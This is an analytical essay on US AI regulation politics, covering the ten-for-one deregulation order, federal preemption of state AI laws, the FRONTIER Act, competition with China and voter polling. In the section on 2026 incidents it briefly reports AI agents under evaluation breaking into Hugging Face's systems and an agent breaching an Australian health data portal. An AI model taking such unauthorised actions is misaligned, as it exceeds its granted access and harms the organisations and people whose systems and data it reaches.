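| National security | Security is the main direct benefit and, for a binding rule, OIRA agrees there is "good cause" to skip public comment | No |
| Emergency | The rule addresses a critical matter such as health, safety or finance | Usually, but later |
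| Legal deadline | A law or court order sets an imminent deadline | Yes, as soon as practicable |
| Trivial cost | For example, $50,000 in total | Possibly not |
| White House request | The president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks for an exemption | No |

A rule on models that could help someone build a weapon might well meet the first half of the national security test. The second half, good cause, is harder to meet because agencies usually claim it when they have no time to consult the public. A department that spent a year consulting on how to test AI models would struggle to make that claim, so a hurried rule is more likely to qualify for the exemption than a careful one.

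If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill became law and set a deadline for testing rules, the order's exemption for legal deadlines would let the Energy Department issue them, but the department would have to repeal ten other rules afterwards. A Democrat who voted for AI testing might therefore be voting indirectly to weaken rules on something else.

The last row of the table shows that the order is a weaker barrier than it looks, because the president's staff can exempt an AI rule he wants. Without an exemption, an agency would have to spend a lot of effort on a rule that nobody in the White House had asked for. The order also doesn't bind Congress or the states, so it can't be why safety bills stall in the Senate.

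### Promises to supporters and allies

Reputation probably matters more in the Republican Party. The political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. In their account, Democratic leaders win support by offering particular policies to particular groups, while Republican leaders pledge loyalty to broad values. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, drew on their work in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

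If Democrats treat regulation as a series of requests from different groups and Republicans oppose it on principle, backing the same AI rule is politically harder for a Republican. A Republican who backs it makes an exception to that principle, and supporters of rules on banks or chemicals can then ask why their own case is any weaker.

Allied firms and experts expect Trump to deregulate. He chose two investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as AI advisers. *Will Trump Embrace the AI Future or Succumb to His Protectionist Impulses?* (Nicastro, 2025) collected the hopes of free-market analysts at the start of his term. One of them, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, saw Biden's requirement that companies report their models to the government as a sign that Biden cared more about AI's risks than its benefits. A similar requirement under Trump would have disappointed the people who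 had welcomed his return.

Trump has made exceptions to his deregulation agenda, however. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, he barred every federal agency from contracting with the company. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, called this a flip-flop and quoted Ball's view that the federal government had become the most aggressive AI regulator in the world. But a hostile article does a president little political damage, and Trump's trade restrictions had already shown that he would upset free-market allies when he cared enough about another goal. The promise to deregulate makes a safety rule more politically damaging, but a president who wanted one badly could probably withstand the damage.

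It's hard to measure the political penalty for making an exception to deregulation more exactly, because the exceptions that leaders decide against are mostly invisible. If a president never proposes a testing law, there is no backlash to observe.

### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, both then at Duke University's business school, reported four studies of whether people judge a problem partly by its proposed remedy. Three were on environmental issues and one was on crime. In the climate experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy to deal with it. Some evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology.

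According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of the Republicans who read about the free-market policy believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The policy made no difference to Democrats. The crime experiment found a similar reaction among people who favoured gun control, who were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

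The 33-point gap among Republicans is very large, and a bigger replication would probably find a smaller one. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, only some of them Republicans. If each version of the climate experiment had 30 Republicans, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. Experiments that try to change people's beliefs about climate change also usually find small effects.

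Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) had a much larger sample (1,056 people) but ran a different test. They found that people who believed less in climate change were also less supportive of a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, and that the link was stronger among Republicans than Democrats. Solution aversion would explain this pattern, but so would the more ordinary possibility that people who doubt a problem don't want to pay for a remedy. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledged that their data couldn't separate the two explanations.

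It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI. Trump's description of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" fits the theory, but one politician's remark can have many causes. The survey of state legislators in 2021 and 2022 fits it less well, because Republicans were much less keen than Democrats on formal regulation yet almost as worried about the risks. Perhaps few people were then proposing rules heavy enough to provoke them. Researchers could easily test the theory directly by telling some Republicans that the remedy for dangerous AI is a federal licence, telling others that it is private insurance, and asking both groups how likely a catastrophe is.

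The gun-control result suggests that Democrats might also underestimate a problem when they dislike its remedy. For example, they might underestimate the burden of complying with fifty sets of state AI laws, because the usual remedy is federal preemption.

### The fight over state laws

A president who wants fewer AI rules can't get them by restraining federal agencies alone, because states are writing most of the rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.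 The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans put in their budget bill in May 2025. A budget bill was attractive because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision in it has to concern the budget. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose access to $42 billion in federal broadband funds.

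After rejecting Cruz's compromise, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn joined Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the provision. Blackburn said it would let "Big Tech" exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. According to Reason, congressional Republicans had recently seemed united behind the policy, yet at least 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted against it. Once Blackburn had abandoned the provision, it was probably going to fail, and senators had little to gain by publicly supporting it. Still, its supporters gave up so easily that it suggests they didn't think deregulation was worth a public fight over children and musicians.

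In November 2025 Trump called on Congress to put a single federal standard in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Some Republicans tried, but the effort failed again. On 11 December he signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). According to Reason, the test was whether a state's laws conflicted with the White House's AI Action Plan. The order spared state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI.

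Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state may change its law to avoid a long court fight. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, though the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change. The new version relies on notices to consumers and, according to EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements.

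In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's original one. EPIC replied that the FTC, too, lacks the power to override them.

In March 2026, the White House gave Congress a framework for legislation. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but it was not purely deregulatory. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) counts five of its seven pillars as requests for new federal action, on child safety, AI-enabled fraud, intellectual property, workforce training and energy infrastructure. The framework would also have left states in charge of protecting children and consumers.

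In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

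They introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would spare nearly all small companies. Those developers would have to report incidents and undergo independent audits. States could not impose new obligations on developers for incident reporting, audits or risk disclosure, but could keep their laws protecting minors. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. That is a striking power for a Republican to propose during a deregulation campaign, and preempting state rules presumably helped make it acceptable.

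Deregulation has also been politically difficult, even in a Republican Congress, so supporters of preemption have had to offer their opponents more over time. The 2025 moratorium offered them almost nothing. The December order exempted several kinds of state law, the March framework added federal protections, and the FRONTIER Act added binding duties for the largest developers.

The November election made the bill's proposed terms stricter again. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't signed on by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues noted that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats can pass the bill in the House without his vote, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually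 needed. A company that wanted a single set of national rules has little reason to lobby Republicans for a bill that leaves stricter state rules in place.

Some Republicans object to preemption for reasons unrelated to helping Democrats. A conservative who wants fewer rules may also want states to govern themselves, and preemption forces a choice between the two. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave states free to act on children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to the FRONTIER Act's original pause by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

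### The federal response to the 2026 incidents

A serious accident should make an exception to a deregulation agenda easier to defend, because a leader can tell supporters that circumstances have changed. A test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Fortune.

Trump still refused to support new rules. Axios reported that in September he rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

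Investigators were more active than rule-makers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating leading AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the breach.

None of these actions required the government to issue a regulation. A voluntary accord creates no legal duty, and Clark's guidance excludes the positions that agencies take in investigations and enforcement cases. The administration could therefore respond to the incidents without finding ten rules to repeal or admitting to an exception. This is what the theory predicts, but it isn't proof, because Trump also feared that rules would slow the industry down. Two months before the attack, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which made audits compulsory. Trump didn't oppose outside auditors as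 such, so the disagreement was largely about compulsion.

In Congress, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Courts can enforce liability without a new agency or new regulations. Companies would still face the cost of defending themselves, however, so the bill is unlikely to please all of Hawley's free-market critics.

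Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and inform Congress about what causes AI incidents. Democrats also plan to investigate whether AI companies disclose such incidents properly.

### Does deregulation have to conflict with AI safety?

In an essay published just after the 2024 election, Ball argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He also complained there that Biden's idea of safety covered too much, citing a federal guide to managing AI risk that advised companies to consult environmental groups and potentially affected communities about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. He thought Republicans could hire good technical staff and let them study a short list of serious dangers.

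Events have partly supported Ball's argument. Some Republicans wanted to disband the AI Safety Institute, but the administration kept it under another name. Ball called his essay an account of an opportunity rather than a prediction. He thought catastrophic AI risk should be researched and evaluated but said it did not yet justify strict regulation. The essay therefore shows how a deregulation agenda might coexist with government scientists who study AI models, but not how it might coexist with a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing.

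Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) was more optimistic. It argued that officials' talk of deregulation was aimed at diversity rules, not engineering safety, and predicted that Trump's AI framework would probably resemble Biden's. A year later the White House framework did nearly the opposite. The NYU centre found that the framework's deregulation centred on the development of frontier models, where the administration wanted neither states nor a new federal body to make rules.

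This is partly because the framework relies on existing regulators, who know their own industries, and not only because of AI companies' influence. A health regulator can set rules for AI in hospitals, but no existing regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that its developer can't control. Refusing to create new agencies is a natural position for anyone who wants smaller government, but it leaves a larger gap in frontier safety than in most other areas of AI policy.

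Republicans do propose AI rules, but their support seems to depend heavily on the subject. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had 12 co-sponsors by Reason's count, including four Republicans. Six Republicans were among the 11 co-sponsors of a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and faces. But Reason named only Blumenthal as a co-sponsor of Hawley's bill on testing frontier models. Exceptions to deregulation are probably easier to defend when they protect children and musicians, who are easy to picture as victims and whose protection is already a conservative cause.

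Fiefia's bill in Utah is closer to AI safety policy. According to Keith, it would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back in the next session.

One of the free-market critics' two main objections to such proposals is that rules accumulate. Another Hawley bill would only require companies to report jobs gained and lost because of AI. Reason magazine called it superficially innocuous but suspected that the data would become a basis for further intervention. Ball gives a better example, which shows that legislators can't be sure advice will stay voluntary. The federal guide he criticized was voluntary, but some state bills treated it as a minimum legal standard, and he found references to it even in legislation from Republican-run Texas.

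The other objection is that rules protect incumbents. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, warned that inconsistent state rules could drive small businesses out of some states. This is a good argument against broad rules, but a weaker one against the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold exempts companies that don't train enormous models. That exemption may shrink, though, as computing gets cheaper and more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold.

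Reason also objects to Hawley's testing bill. It reads the bill as letting the Energy Department nationalize a model the department considers too dangerous, which would discourage companies from building better ones. A narrower bill could require tests without granting that power. The worry that rules will accumulate would remain, since a later Congress could add to the law, but that worry applies to any rule, however useful. A testing requirement should be judged by whether it does more good than existing rules, and the ten-for-one order can't show this because its offsets ignore benefits.

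Many Republicans will accept a new rule if the same bill removes an obstacle they dislike. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill introduced by Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others. The bill would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect households from the costs of data centres. At least 26 of the votes in favour came from Republicans, since Democrats had only 47 seats.

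## How does competition with China raise the cost?

In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test powerful new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version that cut the period to 30 days, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Competition with China was enough to delay and weaken the order, even though testing was voluntary and so hardly conflicted with his deregulation agenda.

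### The argument and its premises

Opponents of AI safety policy seldom spell out the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Safety rules slow American developers down.
2. If American developers slow down, the United States will lose its lead over China.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules reduce.
4. So people who support the rules are endangering the country.

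How much a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies are six months ahead and that both countries progress at the same speed. A law that made companies wait 30 days before each release would take about a month off the American lead. It would do so only once, because companies could train the next model while the government tested the last one. A rule that slowed research itself would do more damage, because the loss would grow every month. If it cut the American pace by a fraction *s*, the lead would run out after 6/*s* months. That is ten years for a 5% slowdown, but only two and a half years for a 20% slowdown. (If Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, a slowdown in America would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.)

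There are few real figures for the cost of compliance, partly because state laws on frontier models are too new to have much of a record. The trade group CCIA's estimate of the value of preemption covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating what an annual audit would cost a frontier developer. Some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But a company that wants everyone to slow down may still object to a rule that slows only American companies.

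The best evidence on the second premise comes from China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for the past four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to register models with the government before releasing them to the public. Companies must also ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and at least 90% of the answers must be ones regulators consider correct.

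The regulation slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI. Chinese models were well behind American ones when the regulation took effect, and the gap looked likely to widen. Instead, Chinese companies began to release models that could compete with American ones on capability and were more efficient.

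Sheehan gives most of the credit for China catching up to its supply of researchers and to large companies with the resources to build at scale, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused it. Without the rules, China might have caught up sooner. The Chinese tests largely concern a model's answers about politics, so they are a poor guide to how long it would take to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. China's regulators had also met companies regularly since 2022, which made enforcement quicker and more reasonable. American officials have less of this experience, though the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

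China's experience shows that a country can impose heavy requirements on AI developers before release and still gain ground. Its rules may also be popular at home. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States, though it doesn't establish how much public opinion influences Beijing. American politicians who assume that China will race ahead without any rules are therefore wrong about the present, and probably about the near future.

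The size of the American lead is also uncertain. Sheehan thinks American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have far more capital and computing power, and he cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also believes America is ahead, but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. A modest testing law won't change the lead much if capital and computing power matter most, but even a small delay uses up a noticeable share of the lead if it is only a few months.

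The third premise depends on what kind of race this is. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, distinguishes two views. Biden's officials saw a race that America could lead but not necessarily win, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, also seems to see it this way. Trump's officials think America can and should win. On the first view, a month's delay loses about a month of advantage. On the second, a month could be decisive if the finish line is near, and almost no safety rule would be worth the delay.

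Nobody knows which view is right. Even if a country can win, winning is worth less if it can't control the system it has built. America leads now, and its models already endanger Americans and their allies. VOA reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If all three were true, a senator who supported testing would have made a bad policy judgment. Saying that the senator is endangering the country turns a disagreement about a 30-day delay into a question of loyalty, which is much harder to answer in a campaign.

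### Why a weak argument can still be costly

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Silicon Valley and, as Sheehan recalls, helped take hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology shares. DeepSeek caught up even though Congress had not passed a mandatory testing law. If Congress had passed one the year before, opponents would have blamed it for DeepSeek's success, and its sponsors would have struggled to prove them wrong because nobody could have observed what would have happened without the law.

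The benefits of the law would have been much harder to see. When a test stops a dangerous release, there is no accident to report, and critics can say the model was harmless all along. A fall in share prices or a Chinese breakthrough, however, makes the news within hours.

It is also easier to blame a senator for a testing law than for the lack of one. An opponent can blame the law on the senator who sponsored it, and donors can pay to repeat the charge. If Congress passes nothing and an accident follows, voters can blame the company that built the model, the president, or any of the other senators who did nothing. So a senator who thinks a testing law would do more good than harm may still find it safer not to support it.

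Public pessimism probably helps the charge as well, because people who already believe that America is losing need less persuading that a new rule would make things worse. In an experiment published in 2019, some Americans rated the United States in AI research and others rated China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46% rated America above average or best in the world, while 52% said the same of China. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) describes a more recent international survey by the polling company Public First, which suggests that people now see America as falling behind.

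Republicans who work for Trump can also face the criticism that AI safety rules would help China. In May 2026 his economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was considering an order requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, "just like an FDA drug", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. About a month later, another speaker told the same network that an "FDA for AI" could lose America the race.

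### What voters choose when they have to choose

Most voters want America to stay ahead of China in AI. In March 2025, 65% thought it worthwhile to try to keep that lead, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found similar support, strongest among men and older people. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for America to lead the world in developing AI.

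But a majority of registered voters wanted stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead, according to a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

How large the majority is depends on the question. The table compares four polls, with the pollsters' own words in quotation marks.

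| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | "taking a careful controlled approach", by holding back tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Change Research, March 2025 | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI becomes riskier | 62% caution, 20% speed |
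| Fox News, December 2025 | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% caution, 19% speed |
| POLITICO, May 2026 (Trump voters only) | Making AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster | Developing AI as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | MAGA: 42% each. Other Trump voters: 54% caution |

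In 1,001 interviews, Fox News (2025) asked voters what the "top priority" should be in AI development. Majorities of every group preferred caution, though Republicans, men and older voters were keener on speed than others. The question named China but mentioned no downside to caution, so a voter could choose careful development while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

Support for caution was weaker when POLITICO's question gave a drawback for each option. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (POLITICO, 2026) found that Trump voters who didn't identify with his "Make America Great Again" movement still preferred safety, while MAGA voters split evenly. Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI altogether, so the even split is about how far to go when China might benefit, not whether to have any rules.

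The AI Policy Institute's question worked in the opposite direction, because it presented faster AI development as helping terrorists and foreign adversaries. A Republican who worries about China could choose caution as a way to hurt China. That probably explains much of the unusual agreement between the parties in the poll, which TIME reported in *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

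The four pollsters interviewed different people at different times, so the table can't show exactly how much the wording mattered. They also treated undecided people differently. Fox recorded 1% as not knowing, while 18% of voters in the Change Research poll and 16% of MAGA voters in the POLITICO poll chose neither side.

Safety gets more support when polls let people rate each goal separately. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors and musicians, also found guardrails more popular than American leadership in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign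 wants AI companies to respect copyright, so it has a stake in the result.

These results suggest that voting for safety rules carries fairly little risk for a politician facing the whole electorate, even after an opponent brings up China. A Republican primary is riskier. MAGA voters probably make up a larger share of a primary electorate than of Trump's voters in general, and among them the China argument already wins over as many people as it loses. If Trump backed the attack, it might win over more than it loses.

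### Experiments on talk of a race

Few researchers have run experiments on whether talk of a race changes people's views on AI. GovAI, then a programme at Oxford University, published the most relevant experiment in 2019.

All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third contained the same warning, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race even if that meant giving up some advantages.

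The nationalist article did little to change people's views on either question. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, which GovAI estimates was a 27% reduction in agreement with more military investment. It's odd that the Hawking article had no clear effect, since its warning was much the same. People may have trusted Musk more on this subject, or the result may be partly chance. The experiment tested three articles on two questions, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time.

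The weak effect of the nationalist article is only slightly reassuring for supporters of safety rules, because everyone in the experiment, including the people who then read no article, had already read about an arms race. Another message about staying ahead could add little. The questions were also about weapons and cooperation, not about testing commercial models. Many respondents didn't see a trade-off between military investment and cooperation. Answers to the two statements had a correlation of just −0.05, so support for military investment barely predicted a person's view of cooperation.

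*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* found a stronger effect in an experiment. Reminding some Chinese internet users of the technological rivalry with America made them more willing to share personal data. A related experimental design, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, first tells some people about privacy violations by private companies, which could show whether rivalry makes people more forgiving of such companies. Giving up some privacy for a national goal resembles giving up some safety for one, but Chinese views on data are weak evidence of how Americans would react to a political attack on an AI testing bill.

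### Acting with other countries

The parties disagree much more about working with foreign governments than about protecting the public from AI at home. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and 51% chose coordination while 49% chose acting independently. Six in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, six in 10 Republicans preferred to act alone, and independents split evenly.

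In the same poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought that regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The parties differed by about 6 points on that question, compared with about 20 on coordination. Disputes over treaties and international bodies are much older than AI, so Republicans' answers on coordination probably reflect views they already held. AI also revived an old argument in Colorado, about race and insurance.

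A safety bill that also calls for international standards may therefore lose Republicans who would have supported its domestic parts. The Fox question mentioned "other countries" without naming China, and coordination with Britain might well draw more support than coordination with China.

Republicans respond differently when the proposal sounds like American power. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed about 750 Republican voters. One question described Trump sitting down with China and forcing it to accept American rules on AI. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that the group's press release said Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China. The question described a victory and credited Trump with it, so the result is poor evidence of support for an ordinary agreement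 requiring concessions from America too. It does suggest that a Republican president could sell talks with China to his voters more easily than a Democratic one could.

### When rivalry supports safety rules

Some safety policies protect the American lead, so competition with China is a reason to support them. In the invented example, a 30-day test shortened America's six-month lead by one month. A spy who copied the best American model would erase all six months at once. A rule requiring companies to protect their models from theft could slow the companies slightly and still leave America further ahead than it would be without one. In the 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, a majority of voters supported stricter security at AI companies, and many worried that China would steal the companies' models.

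Testing for hostile use has a similar appeal. Among the Republicans whom Americans for Responsible Innovation surveyed, 85% supported independent audits to check that advanced AI systems were secure and posed no major national security risks. When asked how Washington should treat risky AI systems, half chose an FDA-style review, 41% said the government must approve systems as safe and secure before release, and only 9% said "neither". Both kinds of review were compulsory, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Republicans would prefer voluntary tests. But they show that comparing AI testing to the FDA doesn't automatically put Republican voters off.

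The argument also has supporters inside the government. Trump's June 2026 order was a compromise between security officials who wanted mandatory reviews before release and colleagues who wanted faster development, according to the June issue of an *AI policy newsletter* (2026). The security officials didn't get mandatory reviews, but they got a new clearinghouse to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. Werbach writes that the administration had earlier narrowed the government's work on AI standards to cybersecurity and to keeping AI systems in line with their developers' intentions, because failures in those areas could undermine national security.

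Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips or AI models to other countries, could help safety indirectly. If they keep China further behind, America will have more time for testing. They are fairly popular: in the 2024 poll, 63% of voters, with 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats, wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

Rivalry with China can also lead to looser controls. According to Werbach, Biden tried to delay China's most advanced AI by restricting its access to technology, while Trump prefers to spread American chips and models around the world, even when Chinese companies use some of them. Trump's officials hope that foreign dependence on American technology will give Washington influence over how others use it. Supporters of both policies say they help America win, so a politician who supports export controls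 for safety reasons can still be accused of giving away markets to Chinese competitors.

Relying on national security arguments has other drawbacks for supporters of safety. These arguments work best for theft, cyberattacks and weapons, which involve an enemy. They are less useful for a rule against accidents, unless an accident would also leave the country open to attack. And if politicians justify every rule as a way to beat China, they make it harder to defend sharing safety information with China when both countries would benefit.

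### The U.S.–China dialogue

The two governments have tried to share some of that information anyway. In late 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike. On 15 May 2026 Trump described China as a strong second in AI and said the two countries had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to the May issue of the *AI policy newsletter* (2026). He cancelled his own testing order the same month to protect America's lead, so he apparently saw no contradiction between racing with China and talking to it.

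The talks became official during Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement kept the term "AI", though Beijing's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

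McGuire thought these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. A year earlier, Werbach had pointed out that the most dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown weaknesses in software, are also useful to armies and spies, so neither government is likely to give them up. An incident channel partly avoids this problem because it only requires a government to say when something has gone wrong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, for example an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

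Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other about serious AI incidents, both governments would need systems that require major AI companies to report them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. If he is right, Trump's agreement with Xi gives Washington a reason to make incident reporting compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would. Opponents can attack that requirement as a burden in the race with China.

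The latest stage came in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents. The United States also expected to exchange best practices with China for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Bessent described this exchange as a plan, and it would not require any American company to submit a model. But Republicans who support a testing law can now point out that Trump's Treasury Secretary wants to discuss such tests with Beijing, which makes it harder for opponents to call their bill a gift to China.

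## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI rules?

Republican and Democratic voters disagree less about AI rules than their representatives in Congress do. In most polls from 2026, majorities of both parties' supporters wanted more regulation, but the Democratic majority was about 20 points larger. The gap is smaller when pollsters ask about goals or particular safeguards, and larger when they ask about Trump.

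### Polls from 2026

In a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap between the parties was smaller in a July YouGov survey, in which 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC survey, the parties agreed more about what the government should do. They gave similar weight to protecting workers, promoting innovation and keeping AI under human control, the last of which about 8 in 10 adults considered at least very important. They differed over environmental harm and competition with other countries, which had divided them long before AI.

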